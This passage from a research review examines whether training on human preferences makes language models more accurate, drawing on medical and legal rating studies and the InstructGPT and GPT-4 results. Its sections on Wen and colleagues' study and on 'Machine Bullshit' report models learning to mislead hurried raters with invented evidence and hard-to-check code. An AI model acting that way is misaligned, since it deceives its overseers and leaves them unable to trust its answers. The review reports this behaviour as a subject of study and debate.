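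Training on preference pairs can also reduce accuracy. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained a model on more than 8,000 patient records from a Chinese hospital. They compared a version trained only on example answers with one that also went through DPO. After DPO, the share of initial diagnoses that exactly matched the record fell from 16.1% to 4.6%, and the share that matched at least partly fell from 87.5% to 41.3%. Average accuracy on three other decisions hardly changed (76.7% to 76.0%). The preferred answers apparently came from the records and the rejected ones from the model, so the study doesn't show that physicians' choices caused the drop.

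The same project did collect physicians' preferences, but only to evaluate models. Two specialists reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each answer. They compared a version of the model trained on example answers, a version that had gone through reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, and the treating physician's original plan. They chose the version trained on examples as best 51.2% of the time, the reinforcement learning version 26.2% and the physician's plan about 23%. The reinforcement learning version had scored better on most automatic measures, and the specialists found unsupported statements in 15% of its answers, compared with 18.5% for the version they preferred.

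Used as preference labels, those choices would have favoured the model with slightly more unsupported statements. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) warn in the journal version that the two specialists agreed only marginally. The specialists' low opinion of the original plans also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because the automatic tests counted an answer as correct when it matched those plans.

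No study found for this report trained the same model on labels from different panels of physicians and compared the results. Zheng and colleagues came closest. They trained a small model on physicians' labels to grade answers, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.782 to 0.844 against the mostly junior group and from 0.771 to 0.808 against the more senior one. The larger gain with the junior group might mean that the model learned some of that group's habits along with standards that both groups share. Testing this would require training a separate grader on each group's labels and seeing where the two differ. The same experiment with a model that answers patients could show whether a more cautious panel's labels would make the model send more people to emergency care, and whether they would change its factual claims.

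## Lawyers as raters: disagreement over legal work

Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether the cases cited in a legal answer exist, whether its quotations are exact and what a statute says. But competent lawyers can disagree about whether the statute covers the client's situation, which claim to bring first or how to word a clause.

A question from the Greek bar exam contains both kinds of statement. A dermatologist's assistant uses a mislabelled bottle and burns a patient's face with pure acid, and the candidate must say who is liable. The official examiners give each answer a single mark, with no explicit guidelines. In *GREEKBARBENCH*, Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) had two licensed Greek lawyers give models' answers separate scores out of 10 for the facts of the case, the cited articles and the analysis. Here the articles include the one that makes employers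 liable for damage their employees cause at work, and the analysis should conclude that both the assistant and the dermatologist are liable.

A rater can check the facts and articles against the case and the legal code, but assessing the analysis takes more judgement. The final score is the average of all three, so an answer that scores 4 for facts and 10 for the other two receives the same 8 as one that scores 4 for analysis and 10 for the other two.

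Checking some statements takes both a search and judgement. A trainee can confirm that a cited case is real, but judging whether it supports the point may take an experienced lawyer. Court results aren't a reliable way to grade the arguable parts. *JudgmentBench* notes that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad for the client, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side.

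### Jurisdiction and competent raters

Suppose a user asks whether a bicycle is legally a vehicle. It is in Quebec, according to Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) in *JUDGEBERT*, because the legal term there covers anything moved by mechanical or human force. It isn't in California, whose Vehicle Code excludes devices moved only by human power.

A California lawyer who graded a Quebec answer from memory could mark a correct "yes" as wrong. Four more California lawyers might well share this systematic bias, and the panel would then agree on the wrong label. If the user doesn't say where they live, lawyers from the two places could give opposite labels without either being mistaken, as physicians can when they picture different patients.

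Developers therefore need raters who know the law that applies to each question, and such people can be scarce. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) wanted experts on the European Union's AI Act for *AIReg-Bench*, a test of regulatory compliance. Very few were willing and able to do long rating tasks, so they also accepted people with general legal training.

Lawyers' competence varies within a country too. JudgmentBench used American tasks and raters, and let lawyers skip work outside their expertise. They never skipped some litigation tasks, but they skipped the task of summarising a credit agreement for a securities filing 22% of the time.

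National law may also be where models most need competent raters. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich and found lower scores on Swiss law than on international or general topics. Language may explain part of the gap, since the models also did worse in German than in English.

### Choosing between answers or scoring them

A developer can ask lawyers to pick the better of two answers or to score each one against a rubric. *JudgmentBench* compared the two methods on 30 tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The tasks resemble work at large American law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour or outlining objections to a subpoena. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with deductions for faults such as hallucinations.

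The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. They generated 50 versions of each answer at each level. For each task, a lawyer saw one version from each level, then either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs.

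The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences in about 242 hours. Eleven of them, from two large firms, worked for free, and the researchers valued their time at $1,000 an hour. A data company recruited the other 40, whose time the researchers valued at $125 an hour. The total of about $48,500 is an estimate of what the time was worth, not what anyone paid. The firm lawyers accounted for about 21 of the 242 hours but 43% of the estimated value.

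| Measure | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the intended better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Preferences did better than rubric scores on both measures of quality and took less than half the time. At $125 an hour, a typical preference would cost $4 and a typical rubric score about $10. The advantage in quality looks much larger in the rank correlations than in the single judgements because the correlations pool many lawyers' judgements.

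The win rate, in the first row, treats each judgement separately. Chance would give 50%, so a single preference was only a moderately reliable guide to the intended order. The rank correlation combines all the lawyers' judgements on a task to rank the three levels, then compares that ranking with the intended one. Each pair of levels received about 17 preferences per task. If each preference is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. At the rubrics' rate of 54.2%, a majority would be right only 64% of the time.

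The actual results were close to this calculation. Pooled preferences put two levels in the intended order in 91% of cases, and pooled rubric scores did so in 57%. Rank correlation also exaggerates small differences when there are only three items, because swapping two neighbours reduces it from 1 to 0.5. A high correlation therefore shows that a large group of lawyers can recover the order, but it is weak evidence that one lawyer's label is reliable. The win rate is more useful to a developer who buys one label per comparison.

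Pooling also can't correct a rubric that rewards something other than the intended qualities. Answers from different levels scored the same on about three-quarters of the positive criteria. The excellent answer scored higher than the good one in 13.3% of comparisons and lower in 11.1%. Different rubrics might have distinguished the levels better.

### Length and accuracy in the lawyers' choices

Because the better answers were nearly always longer, a shared preference for length could have produced the same high correlation. Twelve of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons using the longer rewrites of the weaker answers. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so they now chose the longer, supposedly weaker answer more often.

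If length adds a fixed amount L to the excellent answer's share when it is longer and subtracts the same amount when it is shorter, and everything else adds Q, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. About 66% of the original advantage over chance is therefore associated with length. With equal lengths, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time, and a majority of 17 lawyers would identify it about 72% of the time instead of 93%.

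The estimate is imprecise because only 12 lawyers took part. The share left for other qualities could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers.

None of these figures directly measures factual accuracy. The researchers defined quality through the instructions they gave the model, so an "excellent" answer that cited a non-existent case would still count as the right choice. Nobody checked whether the "excellent" answers contained fewer false statements, and "precision" meant close work with exact wording rather than correctness.

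When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, it deducted an average of 1.9 points from answers intended to be intermediate and 3.0 from those intended to be excellent. This suggests that answers intended to be better may not be more accurate. Deductions also cover irrelevant material and other faults, so they aren't a count of false statements, but longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong.

Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the intended better answer less often (55.7% of the time) than those with four to seven years (74.3%). The senior group had only seven lawyers, so chance may explain some of the gap. The senior lawyers may also have been less impressed by length, or have valued different qualities. The result is a poor basis for hiring junior raters, because the intended order of the answers is open to question.

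### Agreement on different legal tasks

Several projects have measured how much legal raters agree on very different kinds of work. For AIReg-Bench, a language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as credit-scoring software. Six raters, a mix of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, judged whether the excerpts complied with the AI Act. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

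Marino and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. This statistic is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

so 0 means agreement no better than chance. Much of the disagreement came from one rater who leaned about 0.9 points low and another who leaned 0.6 points high. Without those two, alpha would be 0.786, but the researchers kept their scores to avoid choosing raters after seeing the results.

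Raters disagreed most about an excerpt on a credit-scoring system's risk management, which one rater scored 1 and the other two scored 5. The project uses the median score as its reference label, so the excerpt is labelled very likely to comply, even though one of the three legally trained raters thought the opposite.

The raters may also have missed violations. The researchers had steered two-thirds of the excerpts towards breaking the law, and those excerpts received 240 of the 360 scores. Raters gave only 141 scores of 1 or 2 in the whole dataset, so at least 41% of those 240 scores must have been 3 or higher. Another explanation is that the model often failed to write the intended violation. Because the project treats the raters' scores as the truth, it can't distinguish between these explanations.

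Raters agreed much less on whether a simplified text keeps its legal meaning. For JUDGEBERT, GPT-4 simplified 297 passages from French-language insurance forms used in Quebec. Five law students scored the results from 1 to 10. Their alpha was only 0.10, and their raw agreement was 26%.

The scoring method probably magnified the students' differences. They first placed each text in one of three bands, which had top scores of 10, 6 and 1, and then subtracted a point for every error. Two students who found the same single error could give scores of 9 and 5 if they had chosen different bands, or 9 and 1 if one considered the text hopeless. Three students gave more perfect scores, while the other two gave more scores of 1. The students also saw each passage without the rest of the contract, so they may have imagined different surrounding terms.

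Beauchemin and colleagues averaged the five scores and used the averages to train an automatic measure of legal meaning. If three students give a text 10 and two give it 1, the average is 6.4. Training on that average would teach the measure to score the text as slightly flawed, although no student thought it was.

The rating guide also shows how hard legal errors are to define. Its example of a consistency error is a text that switches between "automobile" and "vehicle". Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout doesn't count as a consistency error, although the two terms have different legal meanings in Quebec. A student would have to notice the change in meaning and record it as another type of error.

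For LEXam, three experts with Swiss law degrees independently scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Fan and colleagues found that two experts' scores for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. The correlation between experts was 0.70, but weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises larger gaps more heavily, was 0.49. One reason the two measures can differ is that when one grader is consistently stricter than another, kappa falls but correlation doesn't. If one grader gives three answers 8, 6 and 4 and another gives them 6, 4 and 2, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. This difference wouldn't affect preference labels, because both graders would put the answers in the same order.

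| Source | What raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Marino and colleagues | Compliance with the AI Act, 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.65 |
| Beauchemin and colleagues | Preservation of legal meaning, 1 to 10 | Alpha 0.10 |
| Fan and colleagues | Law exam answers, 0 to 10 | Correlation 0.70, weighted kappa 0.49 |
| *JudgmentBench* | Legal work scored against a rubric | Reliability 0.44 |
| *JudgmentBench* | Preferences between quality levels | 55% raw agreement |

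The statistics in the table are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty. Even two alphas can differ when raters disagree by the same amount. Suppose the average squared difference between raters' scores is 2 on each of two tests. If one test mixes very good and very bad answers, the average squared difference expected by chance might be 6, and alpha would be 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. If the other test's answers are all of similar quality, the difference expected by chance might be 2.2, and alpha would be 0.09. The AI Act excerpts were designed to range from compliant to non-compliant, which may have raised their alpha.

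The last row also needs careful interpretation because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers. Two independent raters who each favour the intended better level 66.9% of the time would agree in 55.7% of cases. The lawyers agreed in 55.3%, about as often as their general preference for the intended better level would predict.

### Reward models for legal answers

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained models to judge legal answers, but used labels from other language models instead of lawyers. They wanted these models to prefer answers that the supplied passages support, and to prefer responses that decline to answer when the passages don't contain the answer.

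The researchers began with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and the passage that supports it. For each question, they assembled six sets of ten passages, three with the supporting passage and three without it. Four language models then answered each question with each of its six sets, giving 2,400 answers.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled whether each answer attempted the question and, if so, whether it was faithful to the passages, correct and complete. When the supporting passage was present, a fixed rule ranked attempts above refusals, then compared answers on faithfulness, correctness and completeness, in that order. When the passage was missing, the rule ranked refusals above attempts. Ties were common, and the 3,600 comparisons produced 1,220 preference pairs.

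The labels drew on lawyers' knowledge only through the questions, passages and reference answers. Three more models repeated the labelling, and 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred answer. The labels therefore don't depend much on which model supplies them, but the models could share mistakes that a Victorian criminal lawyer would catch. Of the pairs, 957 (78%) concerned whether to answer at all, and only 56 were decided by whether the legal conclusion was correct.

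The researchers trained Ministral-8B, a small open model, with DPO and measured how often it scored the preferred answer above the other.

| Training pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs about using supplied text | 67.6% |
| Original legal pairs and general pairs | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs with balanced lengths | 81.8% |
| Balanced legal pairs and general pairs | 84.9% |

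The best version was 25.6 percentage points more accurate than the untrained model at judging between two existing answers. Franzone and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models write more accurate legal answers.

The researchers blamed the weak results with the original legal pairs on differences in length. A typical refusal had 11 or 12 tokens (words or parts of words), while an attempted answer had around 100. DPO adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token, so length can affect training separately from the quality of the answer. To balance the lengths, they had Ministral-8B replace many of the short answers with longer ones.

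The replacement changed the content of the answers as well as their length. When an original pair contrasted a good answer with a needless refusal, the rewriting replaced the refusal with a confident answer written without the passages. Correct refusals stayed refusals but became longer. A refusal in the balanced legal pairs was therefore usually the preferred answer, so the model got little practice at recognising when it should not refuse. The test pairs had gone through the same rewriting, so part of the 25.6-point gain may come from recognising Ministral-8B's rewritten answers.

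Tests on American law avoid that problem. One test used 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, each with the relevant statute. Training raised Ministral-8B's accuracy at choosing the conclusion the statute supports from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, the model chose "yes" almost every time, so it got all the questions right where the answer was "yes" but only 0.3% where the answer was "no". Training raised its accuracy on the "no" questions to 74.2% but lowered it on the "yes" questions to 60.7%. Two other models gained less than three percentage points each.

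On 117 questions from the American bar exam, Ministral-8B improved only from 56.4% to 60.7%, which could be due to chance. The housing questions mostly require reading a supplied statute, while the bar exam questions require applying law to complicated facts. Training on Victorian criminal law may therefore have taught the model to compare an answer with a source, which is useful in any jurisdiction, but not much about applying American law.

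## Whether training on human preferences makes models more accurate

Several research teams have compared general-purpose models before and after training on raters' preferences, which few of the medical and legal projects did. The teams' results conflict, partly because they chose different "before" versions. OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with two "before" versions shows how much that choice matters.

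### InstructGPT's two baselines

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They measured this on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, so the result is about faithfulness to that text.

That comparison combines the effects of the example answers and the preferences, though. To see what the preferences added, one has to compare InstructGPT with a model that trained only on the example answers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, gives those figures:

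| Version | Answers with invented content | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| Example answers only | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 41.3% |

InstructGPT's rate of invented content is 17.2% in the post and 21% in the paper, but both figures support the same conclusion. The model trained only on example answers invented content least often, and InstructGPT, which was also trained on preferences, did so more than twice as often. Raters still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest example-only model 73.4% of the time. Those comparisons covered every kind of request, and more than half of the requests were for creative writing or brainstorming, where invention does no harm.

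Longer answers could explain the higher rate. Raters marked whether each answer contained any invented content, so an answer with more claims had more chances to be marked as containing some. If each claim had a 2% chance of being invented, at least one invented claim would appear in 7.8% of answers with four claims and 16.6% of answers with nine. OpenAI's table doesn't give the answers' lengths, so this remains a guess.

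The comparison also doesn't perfectly isolate the preference step. OpenAI trained the example-only model on 16 passes through the example answers, but the starting model for reinforcement learning got only two, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. These training differences may explain some of the difference in invented content.

On TruthfulQA, preferences seem to have helped a great deal. The test has 817 short questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Automatic graders judged whether each answer was true and whether it was also informative. The results for the largest models were:

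| Prompt | Version | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Ordinary | Example answers only | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| Ordinary | InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Told to decline if unsure | GPT-3 | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Told to decline if unsure | Example answers only | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| Told to decline if unsure | InstructGPT | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, training on example answers nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the gain came from uninformative answers. Adding training on human preferences raised the share of true and informative answers from 27.1% to 68.9%. This increase is the best evidence from InstructGPT that training on preferences can improve factuality.

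The second prompt instructed the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With this prompt, the example-only model gave more true answers than InstructGPT, but fewer that were both true and informative. The example-only model therefore ranks above InstructGPT only if refusals count as successes.

The gain also depended on the model's size. With the ordinary prompt, the smallest InstructGPT model gave true and informative answers 28.5% of the time, compared with 26.7% for its counterpart trained only on examples. When people graded the answers, the InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

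The larger models probably didn't learn many new facts from preferences. OpenAI described the procedure as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it took less than 2% of the computing and data used in the original training. The models more likely became better at choosing a sound answer over a popular myth. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and cautious answers are often correct on questions about myths.

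Ouyang and colleagues suspect the same instruction made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed them to "some experts". They think it accepted the false premise because few training prompts contained one.

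Reading-comprehension tests gave less favourable results. On SQuADv2, where the answer is a short phrase from a supplied passage, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100 without worked examples in the prompt, and the example-only model scored 57.7. A version then trained on preferences alone scored 43.7. For the final InstructGPT, OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, which raised the score to 59.9.

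A lower score on such tests doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, because the tests measure how closely an answer's words match a reference phrase. In DROP, a similar test, one reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is right, but it scores only 0.4 out of 1 if every word counts.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) also used the TruthfulQA questions but reached the opposite conclusion. Several models chose from four or five options before and after training, and their accuracy fell by 25% on average. This is probably a relative change, such as from 40% to 30%, because a figure caption in the paper describes it as a slight decrease. Most of the fall came from training on example answers rather than from the preference step.

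The multiple-choice format may explain part of the conflict with InstructGPT's results, because it gives no credit for declining to answer, hedging or explaining that a question rests on a myth. Raters can reward all three in a written answer. The two projects also used different models and training data.

### GPT-4 and calibration

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a similar comparison for OpenAI's next major model. The model answered the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after post-training, which covers everything developers do after the initial training on text. Its average score hardly changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. On individual exams, for example, its score rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination and fell from 72.5% to 66.2% on Advanced Placement Art History. These exams test reasoning as well as recall, so the average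 is only rough evidence about factual accuracy.

The GPT-4 Technical Report found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training, and that post-training improved it greatly. But post-training also worsened the model's calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions before post-training and noticeably less so afterwards.

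Training can improve accuracy while making calibration worse, as the formula for the trained model's probabilities shows. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives two possible answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, so on questions like this the first answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.5 higher, then at β = 0.1 training multiplies its odds by e^5, or about 148. Its probability rises to 99.7%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

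The first answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the model is now badly overconfident, but it is also more accurate. When it picked answers at random according to its original probabilities, it was right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Now it almost always gives the first answer, so it is right about 70% of the time. If the reward model had favoured the second answer by the same amount, accuracy would have fallen to about 31%, with nearly the same overconfidence.

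In the favourable case, the first answer was already the model's most likely one, so an exam that counts only the most likely option would show no change. GPT-4's flat exam scores are therefore compatible with its worse calibration.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that, under simplified conditions, a calibrated model that predicts text well will produce some false statements even if its training data is ideal. According to the paper, this is consistent with developers' use of post-training, which reduces both hallucination and calibration.

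Poor calibration still matters to users, because a model's confident tone is then of little help in deciding whether to check an answer. One remedy is to correct the model's confidence after training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does this using the version from before post-training, and leaves the trained model unchanged. It warns that better calibration could also lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

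### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

If raters can't tell which answers are right, preference training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning. The models had already been trained on human-written examples before this step, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

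The question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The correct answers came from three to five people with no time limit, so the task measured faithfulness to the passage.

The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. The model was Deepseek-Coder, which also has 7 billion parameters. A program it wrote counted as correct only if it passed every automatic test for the problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

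Wen and colleagues used three rewards. Two came from reward models for question answering, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on public votes in Chatbot Arena, which is closer to ordinary training on general preferences.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they simulated a hurried rater. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

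Thirty-five people judged the question-answering outputs and had three minutes for each. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

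| Measure | Answers, reward from task judgements | Answers, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the higher approval didn't reflect better answers. The last two rows use only questions that both versions got wrong, so differences in difficulty can't explain the increase. In the first set-up, people did worse than chance after the model's training. They also stated 100% confidence more often when they were wrong.

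Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the increase. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of people, depending on the set-up, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible ones. People also tried at least as hard, using the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds compared with 540). When Wen and colleagues trained a model to be correct instead of to satisfy the flawed rewards, its correctness improved and its mistakes misled people far less often.

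The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the person judging it cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The earlier model also contradicted itself more often, sometimes arguing for one answer and then the other.

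In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. People found the code hard to follow and relied on tests instead, but wrong programs often passed the three to five tests people wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to see.

Three minutes is very little time for this kind of passage, since reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed would take about a quarter of an hour. Wen and colleagues didn't test people who had more time or greater skill, so their results apply to hurried evaluation, though that resembles much of the rating work that developers pay for.

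### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this work and found problems in its code. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the question-answering model. According to their GPT-4o comparison of the full and shortened stories, the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions.

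This almost guaranteed that correctness would barely change. If a model can work out the answer to 13% of two-choice questions and has to guess the rest, its expected accuracy is at most 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5, or about 57%. The original model was already at about 52%, so it could gain very little reward by being right more often and much more by arguing more convincingly.

The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument without the story, so they could assess whether an argument sounded right but not whether the story supported it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

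They then switched to Llama 3.1, let the model reason step by step, and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. With a reward model trained on general preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model without access to the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the full story, although a weaker model might not have been able to use it.

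The replication has limits too. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups, and each run took eight specialised chips about three days, so they couldn't run many variations. More importantly, they didn't repeat the human study, so the model might still have become more convincing when it is wrong, even if it is right 72% of the time. In the programming task, the code had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which could have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

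The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that reinforcement learning software commonly shortens text, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still need to do it. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

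The second defence is reasonable, because hurried raters do judge arguments they can't check. The first is weaker, because developers may have to shorten some documents but would normally avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. The people in the study had the full stories, so the finding that they accepted more wrong answers still stands. But the critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this. The experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has the evidence, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

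### Indifference to truth and rewarded guesses

A model can also become less accurate when its claims stop depending on what is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that this indifference to truth increased systematically in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters when they were trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences. It also measures four kinds of this behaviour and how far each could lead users into poor decisions. These models are small, and the result may not hold for larger ones trained with more varied feedback.

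Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this problem. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells every customer that a heater switches off automatically if it falls over, and 80% of heaters do. The chatbot is right 80% of the time, but its answer gives the customer no information about a particular heater. A second chatbot that is right 75% of the time, both for heaters with the feature and for heaters without it, is less accurate but more useful. When it says yes, the chance that the heater has the feature rises from 80% to 92%, and when it says no, the chance falls to 57%.

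Besides human preferences, the way models are tested can encourage them to make unsupported claims. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models first produce falsehoods because initial training on text can't always teach them to tell facts from plausible errors. For example, the year a village bridge opened may appear in only one document, while a famous canal's opening year appears in many. Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think this rarely happens because most tests reward a guess and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

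Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away k points for a wrong one and gives zero for declining. A model with a probability p of being right gains on average by guessing when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

With no penalty for a wrong answer (k = 0), guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, but with a three-point penalty it does so only when confidence is above 75%.

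Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. By accuracy alone, the second ranks higher, 64% to 60%, even though it gives 36 wrong answers and the first gives none. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the second scores 28 and the first scores 60.

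*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, that give models no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how such benchmarks are scored instead of adding separate hallucination tests, because developers compete on the benchmarks that already dominate public rankings.

The same arithmetic applies to raters, who tend to mark down refusals, as Hosking and colleagues found. If raters approve right answers with probability a, wrong answers with probability b and refusals with probability d, guessing earns more approval than declining when

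p × a + (1 − p) × b > d

Raters in Wen and colleagues' second set-up accepted 70.2% of the trained model's wrong answers. Even a model with no chance of being right would gain by guessing, unless those raters approved of refusals at least 70.2% of the time. If raters caught 90% of wrong answers, b would fall to 0.1, and a refusal would need much less approval to be the better choice. Raters and benchmarks both give models an incentive to guess, and improving one wouldn't remove the incentive that comes from the other.

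### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears once one asks what each compared and what it counted as accurate.

| Source | Version before | What counted as accurate | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 | No invented content | Better |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Example answers only | No invented content | Worse |
| Ouyang and colleagues, largest model | Example answers only | True and informative answers to TruthfulQA | Much better |
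| *More RLHF, More Trust?* | No further training | Right option on TruthfulQA | Worse |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | No further training | Right option in exams | About the same |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Example answers only | Answer supported by the story | About the same |
| Chandna and colleagues, full story | Example answers only | Answer supported by the story | Much better |

Comparing a model trained on example answers and human preferences with one trained on neither measures the combined effect of both. This kind of comparison made preference training appear to reduce invented content in InstructGPT, when the example answers had produced the reduction. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, it could make preference training appear responsible for a loss of accuracy that came mostly from the example answers.

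A model can also improve in factuality but not in faithfulness. InstructGPT became better at avoiding popular myths, but it was worse than the example-only model at keeping to a supplied text. A rater who likes fuller answers may reward a summary for including background that the article doesn't contain. That preference does less harm on a short question, such as one about coughing and heart attacks.

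The most important factor may be whether the reward can depend on the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did two runs with Llama 3.1 using the same kind of general preferences, and accuracy rose substantially only when both the model and the reward model were given the story. Human raters who lack the evidence, or the time to read it, are in much the same position as the reward model without the story. None of these studies varied how much time or evidence raters had when labeling the training data, so how much this affects the finished model is still unknown.

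## Feedback aimed at factual errors, from people and from machines

A developer can give raters the evidence and ask them to mark what is wrong with an answer, instead of asking which of two answers they prefer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, using questions that came with passages to answer from. Their raters marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, statements that were wrong or unverifiable according to the passages, and missing information. A "false" statement here means one that isn't faithful to the passages.

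The same group of raters marked errors and made ordinary preference comparisons. Each task took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65, but in that time a rater either marked and corrected one answer or compared four. Marking errors therefore cost about four times as much per answer. The raters agreed more often about errors than about preferences, although they seldom marked exactly the same words.

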